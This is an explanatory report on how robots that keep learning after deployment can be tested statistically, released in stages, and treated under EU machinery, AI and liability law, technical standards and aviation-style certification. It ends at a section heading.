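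Machine safety standards require much lower rates. A *safety function* is a part of a machine that reduces a risk and whose failure would raise that risk, such as the circuit behind an emergency stop. At performance level d, the grade reported for Digit's onboard controller, a safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. Showing this by operation alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, the same number of hours as for injuries.

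Engineers normally calculate a system's failure rate from failure data on its relays, sensors and chips, and from how well the design detects faults or duplicates critical parts. This works because large numbers of identical relays have been in use for years, but a newly trained neural network has no such history.

### Can old evidence count for a new version?

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strictest position, that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version that produced them. It describes reusing results across versions of a machine-learning component as probably infeasible, because engineers can't explain what such a component has learned. If that is right, reliability testing has to start over with every update.

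*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. Assessors rarely know enough to justify a complete prior, so with this method they commit only to a few beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the calculation uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

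Their example is a self-driving car that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the US did in 2013, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. With no prior beliefs, the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death. Now suppose the assessors are already 90% confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer than the target. The least favourable prior puts 90% on a car exactly a hundred times safer and 10% on one that just misses the target. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car meets the target is about

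0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

Here p is the target rate and ε is a hundredth of it. The result reaches 95% after 69 million miles, but the car would have needed 476 million if the assessors had begun with only 10% confidence. Most of the reduction in mileage therefore comes from the prior belief, which Zhao and colleagues suggest basing on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify without machine learning.

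When the maker replaces version A with version B, the assessors must also quantify their confidence that B is no worse than A. The table shows how much clean operation B needs after A has driven 69 million clean miles. The last column rescales the calculation to a robot that must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, after A has run for about 750,000 clean hours.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Extra clean miles for the car | Extra clean hours for the robot |
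|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | about 210,000 |
| 80% | 170 million | about 1.9 million |

Even at 99% confidence, 96 robots would have to run for about three months without a break to support a single update.

A small doubt adds this much testing because A's record can't remove it. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 1% on the possibility that A is almost perfect and B just misses the target, in which case A would also have had a clean record. Each further clean mile with A is evidence against both versions being bad, but not against only B being bad. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for A increases the testing that B needs.

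Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, find similar limits when the software stays the same but the season changes. In their example, a self-driving car has handled 200 summer scenarios without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises confidence in its summer safety from 84.4% to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and further winter driving adds less and less.

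The assessors in that example have a reason to expect summer to be no worse than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. There is no comparable statistic for a retrained policy. A maker could look at its past updates, but to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of updates make the robot more dangerous, it would need about 300 in a row that didn't, and a reliable way to tell whether each one did. The record on task success is discouraging, since small fleets in *Learning from Fleet Experience* sometimes made their policies worse.

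The calculation also depends on what counts as a separate test. Ninety-six robots working under the same lights can log 96 hours in one hour, with none of that time in low evening sun. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to outcomes that may be correlated in this way. A log may also record that a monitor failed without showing whether it stopped a robot needlessly or missed a person. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

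### Judging a new policy from the old one's records

Another approach uses the old policy's recorded episodes to predict how well the new policy would do. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum performance and an error rate δ. The algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ.

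Methods of this kind often rely on *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would be more likely to produce. If the old policy chose a gentle grip 20% of the time and the new one would choose it 40% of the time, each recorded gentle grip counts double. When an episode contains several decisions, the ratios multiply. A three-minute task with one decision per second has 180 ratios, and if the new policy is just 5% more likely to take each recorded action, the episode counts about 6,500 times. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate, making the margin of error too wide to justify approving the new policy. Weighting also can't be used to estimate the result of an action that the old policy never took.

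The method therefore suits short tasks and small changes. Thomas and colleagues tested it on a 16-square grid, a standard simulated problem in which a car has to climb a hill, and a digital marketing task with real data, but not on a physical robot.

Engineers can get a tighter estimate from less data by making statistical assumptions that aren't strictly true. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls such methods "semi-safe". One of them uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies it to self-driving, adopting a new policy only if a cautious estimate of that policy's performance exceeds the estimate for the current policy. The current policy's estimate has no safety margin, so if that estimate is too low by chance, a worse policy could be adopted. In *Policy Learning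 with Abstention* (2025), a similar check kept its error rate at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions, but the data were synthetic.

The risk of error also accumulates when a maker uses the gate repeatedly. The 2015 paper put the risk over k updates at no more than 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. A robot that produced 2,880 versions in a shift would need δ to be about 0.0017% at each gate to keep the total risk below 5%, which would require far more data.

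### Comparing two versions on real robots

Running both versions on the same tasks avoids guessing from old records, but engineers can easily misread the results. Suppose they plan 50 trials of each version, find the new one slightly ahead, and add 20 more to settle the matter. The planned error rate no longer applies, because the extra trials give the new version a second chance to look better by luck.

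A *sequential test* lets engineers check the data repeatedly as trials come in. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one, called STEP, for tasks that either succeed or fail. Engineers set the error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand, then stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

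A later test, N-SCORE, also uses partial progress, so a robot that completes 90% of a task scores higher than one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe how it works. The evidence X starts at 1. After one trial of each version, with scores r between 0 and 1, the engineers update it:

X ← X × (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old))

The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts and is fixed before that result is known. If the new version isn't better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The engineers can therefore check after every pair of trials and accept the new version once X reaches 20. If ξ were 0.5 and the new version were ahead by 0.2 in every pair, X would grow by 10% per pair and pass 20 after 32 pairs. On records from real and simulated robots, N-SCORE needed up to 70%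 fewer trials than tests of a fixed size.

A maker could use the same method for safety by scoring each trial on its peak contact force, so that even trials without a violation would provide information. But the test compares averages, and a version with a lower average force can still have rarer but harder impacts. The test also assumes that trials are independent and come from the same conditions. If the old version runs in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the difference in their scores may be due to the lighting.

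### Releasing a version in stages

Before testing a promising new version, the maker of the warehouse arm freezes it so that the learner can keep training without changing the policy under test. The maker also records which episodes were used to train that version.

The candidate then goes through *regression tests*, a fixed set of tasks that check whether old skills still work. The set should include a re-creation of every past incident. It should also cover behaviour that the update wasn't meant to affect, since Waymo's school-bus fault appeared there. The learner must never train on these test scenes, or it may score well only because it has memorised them.

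The pass mark also matters. Suppose a test covers ten skills with 20 trials each, and a good version succeeds in 98% of trials. If a single failure blocks the release, the test will reject 98% of good versions. If the maker allows two failures per skill, 93% of good versions will pass, but a version that has dropped to 80% on one skill will still pass that skill's test about a fifth of the time.

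Next, the old and new versions go through the same simulated hazards, such as a hand that reaches in late. Simulators are better at ranking policies than at predicting accident rates, so a new version that breaks more limits than the old one should not advance to the next stage, even if its simulated accident rate looks acceptable.

The candidate can then begin *silent running*, also called shadow mode. The old version controls a working robot while the candidate receives the same camera images and proposes actions that the robot doesn't carry out. Engineers can count how many proposals the safety filter would have rejected and look closely at moments when the two versions disagree. This adds no physical risk, but it can't show what the candidate's actions would have caused. If the old version grips a box with 45 newtons and the candidate proposes 35, the recording doesn't show whether the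 box would have slipped. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with monitors that brake a car. A safe outcome doesn't prove that the braking was necessary, so engineers have to use a model to estimate what would have happened without it, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the model.

After that, a few robots run the candidate, preferably at reduced speed or behind barriers. Four robots running for a day provide 96 robot-hours, which gives a 99% chance of revealing a fault that appears every 20 robot-hours on average, but only a 9% chance of revealing one that appears every 1,000. A small trial also limits the damage. If the maker needs an hour to notice the more frequent fault and withdraw the version, 96 robots would have about five failures in that hour, while four would probably have none.

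Aviation uses a similar approach. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type might make about a thousand test flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights. No test programme could cover a whole lifetime of service. The paper argues that regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Safe operation in that period supports confidence in the next, when the fleet is larger. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues that turns this idea into a mathematical policy for self-driving cars. Carmakers already stage some releases, as Tesla did with its early-access group and Waymo with its school-bus fix.

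The maker should write its stop rules before the trial, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result once it has announced a release date. One rule might end the trial after any contact above the force limit, and another might end it if the safety filter intervenes twice as often as before. Someone should also review a random sample of episodes marked as successes, since a policy that misjudges a situation may raise no alarm. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends something similar for automated vehicles. Its safety argument also covers future releases, and makers can use measurements from operation to check whether each claim still holds.

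If a stop rule applies, the maker rolls the robots back to the old version. A robot that switches versions only between episodes, as in *Learning while Deploying*, could still run the withdrawn version for several minutes on a long task unless someone stops it. The maker also has to remove the bad version's episodes from the training data, or the next candidate may learn the same fault. The old version may no longer fit the robot if the gripper pads have worn or engineers have replaced a camera since that version last ran.

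### When versions change too fast to test

A one-day trial on four robots allows at most one release a day, which is far too slow for a robot that retrains every ten seconds. Continuous updating also undermines the aviation approach, because incident-free hours from a small fleet count as evidence for a larger fleet only if both run the same software.

A maker can train a policy continuously but send new versions to the robots only rarely. This may slow learning somewhat. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots that received a new policy every 500 training steps reached 86.7% success at packing phones, while those that waited 1,500 steps reached 80.0%. With 120 trials of each, that gap could be due to chance. More frequent updates don't always improve performance, since robots updated every 100 steps reached only 75.0%.

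Alternatively, a few robots behind a fence could take every update at once, while robots near people run only versions that have passed all the stages. The fenced robots would learn about boxes and bags but not about people, so data on working around people would still have to come from the robots near them.

If robots near people update every few minutes, a staged trial can't finish before the next update. People's protection then depends on the parts that stay fixed, such as force limits, speed limits and the safety filter. Zhao and colleagues point out that even this protection is only approximately constant, because changing the learned part also changes which failures the safety subsystem has to catch. Engineers would therefore have to test the filter against deliberately bad policies as well as the current one, as Nakamura and colleagues did in their experiment with a bag of sweets.

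## What do laws and standards require of a robot that changes?

European Union law will let a robot keep learning after sale, as long as the learning can't weaken its safety functions. The maker must fix the limits of those functions beforehand and define the task and space the robot stays within. Which learned systems need an outside inspection is unsettled, as is the point at which learning legally makes a robot a new machine. US workplace and consumer law has no rules written for learning robots, and China is still developing its standards for humanoids.

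### Who has to comply, and from when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which includes a company that builds machines for its own use. A retailer that designs robot arms for its own warehouses must therefore meet the same requirements as a firm that sells them.

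The Regulation does not cover cars, which have their own approval law, or household appliances for domestic use that are covered by the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot that folds laundry in a home might count as such an appliance, in which case the provisions on learning described below would not apply to it.

The Regulation also exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". Few learning robots would clearly qualify. A standard Franka arm is a commercial product even when a laboratory uses it, and a permanent data-collection site with 96 robots is hard to describe as temporary. A customer's warehouse isn't a laboratory, so a maker can't avoid the Regulation by calling learning there an experiment.

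### What a robot may change about itself

The central text is section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on the safety of control systems. It requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. It also bars any changes to settings or rules by the machine or its operators that could lead to a hazardous situation. The ban expressly covers the machine's "learning phase".

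Suppose the maker of the warehouse arm caps its grip at 65 newtons to protect people's fingers. The arm is allowed to learn that 35 newtons holds a box as well as 45, because both are below the cap. But it must not raise the cap to 80, even if its records show that heavier boxes would then slip less often.

The ban applies only to changes that could create a hazard, so it treats tightening a safety limit differently from loosening one. A wheeled robot that detects its stops getting longer could presumably lower its assumed braking rate from 2 m/s² to 1.5 m/s² and drive more slowly. Raising the assumed rate again on a dry floor is riskier, and the safest legal course is for the maker to set a maximum that the robot can't exceed. The same problem would arise with SafeOpt, the algorithm that widens its own certified range as it gathers measurements. It could widen the range within a limit the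 maker had already justified. But if the range were itself the safety limit, each extension would be a change generated by the machine, and a wrong assumption about smoothness could make that change hazardous.

It is less clear whether the ban also covers the policy. One passage mentions settings and rules together with the limits of safety functions, which suggests that the ban concerns only those functions. But section 1.2.1 repeats the ban further down without mentioning safety functions. If a neural network's weights count as settings, the maker must prevent every learned change that could endanger someone. No maker can guarantee that for a policy exploring near people unless something else makes a bad policy harmless. Both readings therefore favour fixed protection around a policy that changes.

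Three further requirements apply to the control systems of machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can work with more or less independence from people:

- They must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- They must allow recording of data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year.
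- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.

A movement space is fairly easy to enforce, because a simple program can stop an arm at a boundary. A task is harder to define for a vision-language-action model that accepts any spoken instruction. The maker could define the task broadly, as "handling household objects", but would have to assess the risks of everything that phrase covers, including knives and hot pans. A narrow definition makes the assessment manageable and gives the robot less to learn.

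Two other requirements affect exploration. Makers must pay particular attention to preventing anything the machine holds from falling or being ejected. An arm that tries gripping a box with 35 newtons to see whether it slips risks dropping it, though the maker could have the arm practise low over a tray, where a dropped box would hurt nobody. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also tell operators what it is going to do and why. A robot can announce that it is about to try a gentler grip, but it can't tell operators beforehand whether the box will slip.

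### What the logs would show

Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. Another section requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any change to its installed software.

These rules would fix part of the problem with today's accident records, which often don't show what software a robot was running. But the five-year log covers safety software, and a policy that only chooses how to pick up boxes may not count as that. After an accident, an inspector might find a complete history of the force limiter but nothing comparable for the policy that moved the arm. If policy versions did count, a robot that retrained every ten seconds and worked 250 shifts a year would have to log 3.6 million versions in five years. A computer could log that many, but nobody could review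 them all.

Makers keep the logs only to prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation doesn't give an injured worker a right to see them.

### When an outsider has to inspect the robot

Makers can assess most kinds of machinery themselves. According to the European Parliament's summary, six categories must be assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do this. Four of the categories are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such a system built in.

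Both categories depend on whether a learning system performs a safety function. An arm that learns to pack boxes behind a conventional laser scanner falls into neither. An arm that relies on a learning camera system to detect people is covered, but the compulsory inspection applies only to the camera system, not to the packing policy.

In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) describe three ways a notified body can assess a product. It can examine a sample, with the maker then checking that production matches it; approve the maker's quality system; or examine every unit. Examining a sample makes sense when later units are the same as the sample, which won't be true for long if the safety system learns. Locherer and colleagues also report that notified bodies have no accepted, systematic method for assessing AI of this kind, and cite a warning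 that there may be too few of these bodies.

### Does a frozen network "self-evolve"?

The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, and two German sources read the phrase narrowly. *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a law-firm presentation by Launer and Karrasch (2026), says it excludes systems that have finished training and no longer develop. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) agrees, but regards the exclusion as a serious gap because it considers such systems the most important in practice. This narrow reading goes against TÜV AI.Lab's commercial interest, since it belongs to a group of testing companies that would gain work from a broader rule. But the reading also supported its argument that machinery law alone was too weak to replace the EU's AI Act.

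Locherer and colleagues acknowledge that the term is undefined, but they treat third-party assessment as applying to safety components that use machine learning, whether or not those components keep learning.

The wording supports the narrow reading, because a frozen network doesn't evolve and the European Union (2023) introduced the subject in a recital about machines that can learn to perform new actions. But the purpose of the list supports the broad reading. A product can be put in the compulsory category partly because it is unclear how to assess the risks of a new technology, and this is as unclear for a frozen network that misses a crouching worker as for one that keeps learning. The narrow reading would also leave the two categories nearly empty, since hardly any safety component on sale keeps learning.

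The dispute matters less for devices that detect people, which are also on a second list. Makers may assess products on this list themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are standards the EU has officially recognised. Otherwise a notified body must assess them, as the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms. No harmonised standard under the Regulation covers AI yet, so a frozen person detector sold separately might well need outside assessment anyway. If a robot maker builds the same detector into its own machine, it may fall under neither list.

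Retraining by the maker creates a harder case. In *Learning while Deploying*, the robots receive new weights from the cloud between episodes. If a safety detector worked this way, its maker could argue that it never evolves by itself because the company changes it from outside. That argument, if accepted, would let a maker avoid inspection by moving the learning off the robot. Launer and Karrasch's version of the narrow reading appears to avoid this result, because a system that gets new weights every few minutes hasn't finished developing.

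The Commission's guide to the Regulation could provide an official answer, but the part on AI isn't ready. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the group writing the drafts on AI safety functions still hadn't fully approved them. On 5 November, the Commission's expert group endorsed four other chapters. One covers parts of section 1.2.1, including the five-year version log, but not the point about learning. The Commission's guide won't be binding, so a court could read the law differently.

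### When learning makes a new machine

Someone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. A change is a substantial modification only if it is made after the machine is on the market or in service, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

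A maker that advertises a learning robot has planned for it to learn, but may not have planned everything it learns. One example is the arm that drifts towards a faster, riskier style by imitating its own successes, since its maker planned the imitation but not the drift. If the law requires only that the maker planned the learning process, the drift can never be a substantial modification, but it may be one if the maker must have planned the resulting behaviour.

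The AI Act has a similar definition, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Commission hasn't said whether drift along a "bounded but unpredictable trajectory" counts as foreseen. The behavioural reading seems better for safety, because otherwise a maker could widen its exemption by describing its plans more vaguely.

Even unforeseen drift might not count as a substantial modification. The change to the fast arm meets the last part of the definition if the remedy is a new scanner wired into its safety controls. But if the maker can simply restore an older policy, the arm needs no new guard and the change doesn't count, even though workers stood next to the arm for weeks while it was dangerous.

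Before sale, makers of learning robots must still assess hazards that are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, so a maker that plans more learning has more to assess. If the maker planned the learning but nobody could have foreseen its danger, neither the risk assessment nor the definition of a substantial modification covers it. Section 1.2.1 may close this gap, because it bans hazardous changes whether or not the maker foresaw them. On that reading, a robot that learns hazardous behaviour would never have been compliant.

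### What the Digital Omnibus moved

Until this summer, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were also due to apply directly to AI safety components in machines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU published on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed that when it took effect three days later. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, describes the change for machinery as a late amendment that was long contentious.

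In the final text, the European Union moves the Machinery Regulation from one list in the AI Act to another, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the member states. Those acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, along with quality systems, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

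The delegated acts must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires makers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. The arm that drifts towards the fast style has a feedback loop of this general kind. The delegated acts don't have to reflect the exemption in Article 43(4) for learning changes that the maker specified in advance.

Between January 2027 and August 2028, learning machines will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements but not yet the added ones. Makers who follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act will be presumed to comply with the added requirements until there are AI standards specific to machinery.

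Opinions differ on whether the move simplifies anything. The engineering association VDMA supported it in principle but warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution could create more confusion than it removed, and said it would rather keep the original rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, says lawmakers meant to keep the obligations but reorganise them, and that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

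The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), functions that only assist users or improve performance won't automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no danger. A maker could argue that a box-packing policy behind a reliable safety filter fits this description, but the argument fails if the filter can't detect a hand in time.

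### Who pays when a learned action hurts someone

The rules described above aim to prevent harm, while the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 sets out when a maker must compensate people for it. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law, and Launer and Karrasch reported in May that Germany's version was still before parliament.

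Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product, and a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A recital adds that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

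Makers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. For a learning robot, that would often be true and would leave the injured person without compensation. The Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, including updates, that is still within the maker's control. A maker that sends new weights to its fleet every few minutes plainly has such control. It is less clear whether the maker has control if a customer trains the robot on the customer's own computers and the maker never sees the result. In countries that allow it, the maker can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect.

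Under the Directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, although the maker can try to rebut this. A robot arm that learned to reach outside its defined movement space and hit a worker there would probably have broken such a requirement in the Machinery Regulation, so the worker's lawyer wouldn't need to explain what went wrong inside a neural network.

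The two laws set mismatched time limits for suing and for keeping evidence. A person who makes a plausible claim can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. But the data on a robot's safety decisions must be kept for only one year. If a worker sues in the second year, the maker may already have lawfully deleted the most useful record.

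The uncertainty about substantial modification also affects liability. Makers are generally no longer liable ten years after a product reaches the market, but a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period. A recital mentions continuous learning as one way such a modification can happen, which is hard to reconcile with the view that planned learning never counts as a substantial modification.

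### What the technical standards cover

Standards are voluntary, but following a harmonised one creates a presumption that the machine meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Launer and Karrasch point out that courts often use standards to judge whether a maker was negligent. A gap in the standards therefore leaves both makers and courts with less guidance.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other its installation, and the revision incorporated earlier guidance on how hard a robot may press on a person. Such limits suit a learning robot because they apply whatever its policy commands. But they don't establish when a changed policy needs a new assessment. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) finds the same gap throughout robot safety standards, which are written for behaviour that is fixed and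 certified before deployment and include no clear way to recertify a machine as it changes.

ISO 25785-1, which is still in development, covers robots that need active control to balance, including legged ones. These robots fall over when they lose power. Makers of humanoids therefore have no finished international standard for falling, their robots' most distinctive hazard, or for how learning affects it.

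ISO 13482 covers robots that work close to the people they serve. The established edition, from 2014, applies to personal care robots, and a revision widening it to service robots in general was in draft in 2025. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy survey, cites a 2025 edition, which may be that draft. The survey describes requirements for reliable sensors, for managing uncertainty, and for checking decisions with more than one type of sensor. These would help a robot recognize an unfamiliar situation, but they don't address a control policy that changes.

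The standards for *functional safety*, which concern how reliably a protective function works, are the most cautious about software that changes. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four integrity levels, and from the second upwards it advises against software that reconfigures itself while running. The second level allows the same range of dangerous failure rates as performance level d, the grade reported for Digit's controller. A standard can't reverse this advice for neural networks without new methods for showing that they are reliable.

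ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is a first attempt at those methods and, according to IBF Solutions, the first to cover AI and functional safety together. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that engineers have isolated so that it can't affect one. In a learning robot, retraining the person detector changes the first kind, while retraining the box-packing policy changes the second. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the report's guidance into requirements, and was still in draft in 2025. The new draft of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment, also addresses unintended self-developing behaviour. But France told the European Commission's expert group in April that this draft conflicts with the Machinery Regulation on physical guards, so it can't be recognised without restrictions or changes.

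### The United States and China

American workplace law puts the main duty on the employer. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard for robots. It relies on general rules, such as rules on machine guards and on cutting the power before repairs, and on a clause requiring employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. National standards help to show which hazards count as recognised. The US robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts the new ISO 10218.

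This works reasonably well when the employer can observe the robot's behaviour and fence the robot off. It works less well when the maker sends a new policy overnight, because the employer remains responsible for a hazard that may have changed without its knowledge. The general rules don't require the maker to announce a new version. Employers could demand notice in the purchase contract, and those with workers beside the robots have good reason to.

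The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates consumer robots but doesn't approve most products before sale. Companies must report to the agency within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can seek a recall. If a home robot learns a dangerous habit, the company might first need to work out whether the habit came from that home's data or from a policy shared by the whole fleet. If every robot has the policy, waiting for a second injury before reporting would be hard to justify.

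In early 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry released a framework of standards for humanoids and other robots with AI. Safety and ethics make up one of its six parts. Such a framework lays out which standards the country needs, and committees then have to write them. Chinese national standards are also voluntary unless the government makes them mandatory. The framework is therefore not an approval system like the EU's, and a maker can't tell from it alone whether a robot that has learned something new may go back to work among people.

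## What could certification of a learning robot mean?

A certificate normally covers a fixed design, but a robot that keeps learning changes after it is certified. An authority could instead certify each frozen version of the policy, the limits that the policy must stay within, a plan for future changes, a safety argument that the maker keeps up to date, or the maker's process for managing safety. Aviation, medicine and road transport offer precedents for these schemes. As of December 2026, however, there appears to be no public case of an authority approving a robot to keep changing its own policy while it operates around people.

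### Two updates for the warehouse arm

Suppose the warehouse arm usually grips boxes with 45 newtons, and a fixed limiter stops it from exceeding 65. A second limiter holds the arm to 0.5 metres per second whenever a scanner detects someone within 1.5 metres. After a few months of data, the maker is considering two updates. One would raise the grip to 55 newtons, because heavy boxes slip less often at that force. The other would let the arm move at 0.8 metres per second near people, because trials in an empty aisle suggest that it would fill shelves sooner.

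The stronger grip stays within the existing limits, but the higher speed would require someone to relax a limit that protects people. At 0.8 metres per second the arm has about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it has at 0.5, and it travels 16 centimetres instead of 10 during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds.

| What the authority certifies | Grip of 55 newtons | 0.8 m/s near people | Who decides on the update |
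|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen version | After reassessment | After reassessment | The authority |
| Fixed limits | At once | Only with a new certificate | The maker, inside the limits |
| A change plan | If the plan includes it and the tests succeed | Probably outside the plan | The authority in advance, then the maker |
| An up-to-date safety argument | When evidence supports the revised argument | The same, with much more evidence | The maker, with an independent assessor |
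| The maker's organisation | When the maker's own process approves it | The same, unless the authority reserves such changes | The maker, with periodic audits |

### Freezing each version

The most conservative scheme is to train the policy away from the working robots, freeze it and have an authority assess the result. The arm could get both its grip and speed updates this way. For the grip update, the maker would have to show that 55 newtons holds heavy boxes without crushing them and that no other skill has got worse. The speed update would also require measurements of stopping distance and contact force, and a new analysis of how close people come to the arm.

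Aviation regulators favour certifying each new version of a system separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" systems, which stay the same in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. A company may retrain a learned system on data from aircraft in service, but it must show that each new version is safe. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a learning system, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The agency treats assurance of learning systems as a research topic and suggests that it may need new rules, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification.

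The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar approach. Its 2024 guidance relies on "learning assurance", which it defines as planned work to show that a maker has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component performs well enough on unfamiliar data. At first, EASA would accept such components only where their failure would fall outside the two most serious classes. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as ruling out learning during operation in certified environments for now. Makers would have to train offline and introduce updates through a documented change process.

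In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends its work to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, which does not require a person to be present. Accepting reinforcement learning as a training method is compatible with the ban on learning in service, since a maker could be allowed to train the arm's policy by trial and error but required to freeze it before use.

Aviation has a precedent for learned components. The FAA points to the latest collision avoidance standards, which replaced hand-designed scenarios with risk models that engineers developed through machine learning. But Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect the first approvals of AI whose decisions people can't override until 2050. A warehouse arm that picks its own grip would be close to that category, so its maker can't rely on aviation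 for a ready-made certification method.

Even a frozen policy is hard to certify. Aviation's software rules call for engineers to trace each part of a program back to a requirement. An inspector could find the line in a conventional program that sets the grip to 45 newtons, but raising the grip to 55 in a neural network might alter millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The FAA therefore expects to need new methods, possibly including extensive stress tests of the component and the whole aircraft.

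The main objection to freezing is that robots keep running with known faults while the fix waits for approval. Suppose a fault injures someone's hand once every 10,000 robot-hours, and reassessment takes 90 days. A fleet of 96 arms working 16 hours a day would cause about 14 injuries in that time. If the maker instead releases the fix at once, suppose there is a 5% chance that it contains a new fault that injures people ten times as often and goes unnoticed for the same 90 days. The expected number of injuries is then about seven, so waiting isn't always the safer choice.

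Both numbers assume that the arms keep operating as before. The maker could instead slow them down or put them behind barriers until the fix is ready, as Waymo restricted its cars while engineers worked on a remedy. A certificate for a frozen version should therefore include at least one restricted mode that the maker may switch to without asking for approval. The authority could also handle urgent repairs faster than improvements, although the maker would then have a reason to describe its improvements as repairs.

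Even if the policy is frozen, changes in the robot or the warehouse, such as worn gripper pads or a new kind of packaging, can also make a certified version unsafe. The FAA wants developers to consider in advance the whole range of conditions a product will meet in its lifetime, and to handle later departures from that range by monitoring the product in service.

### Certifying the limits

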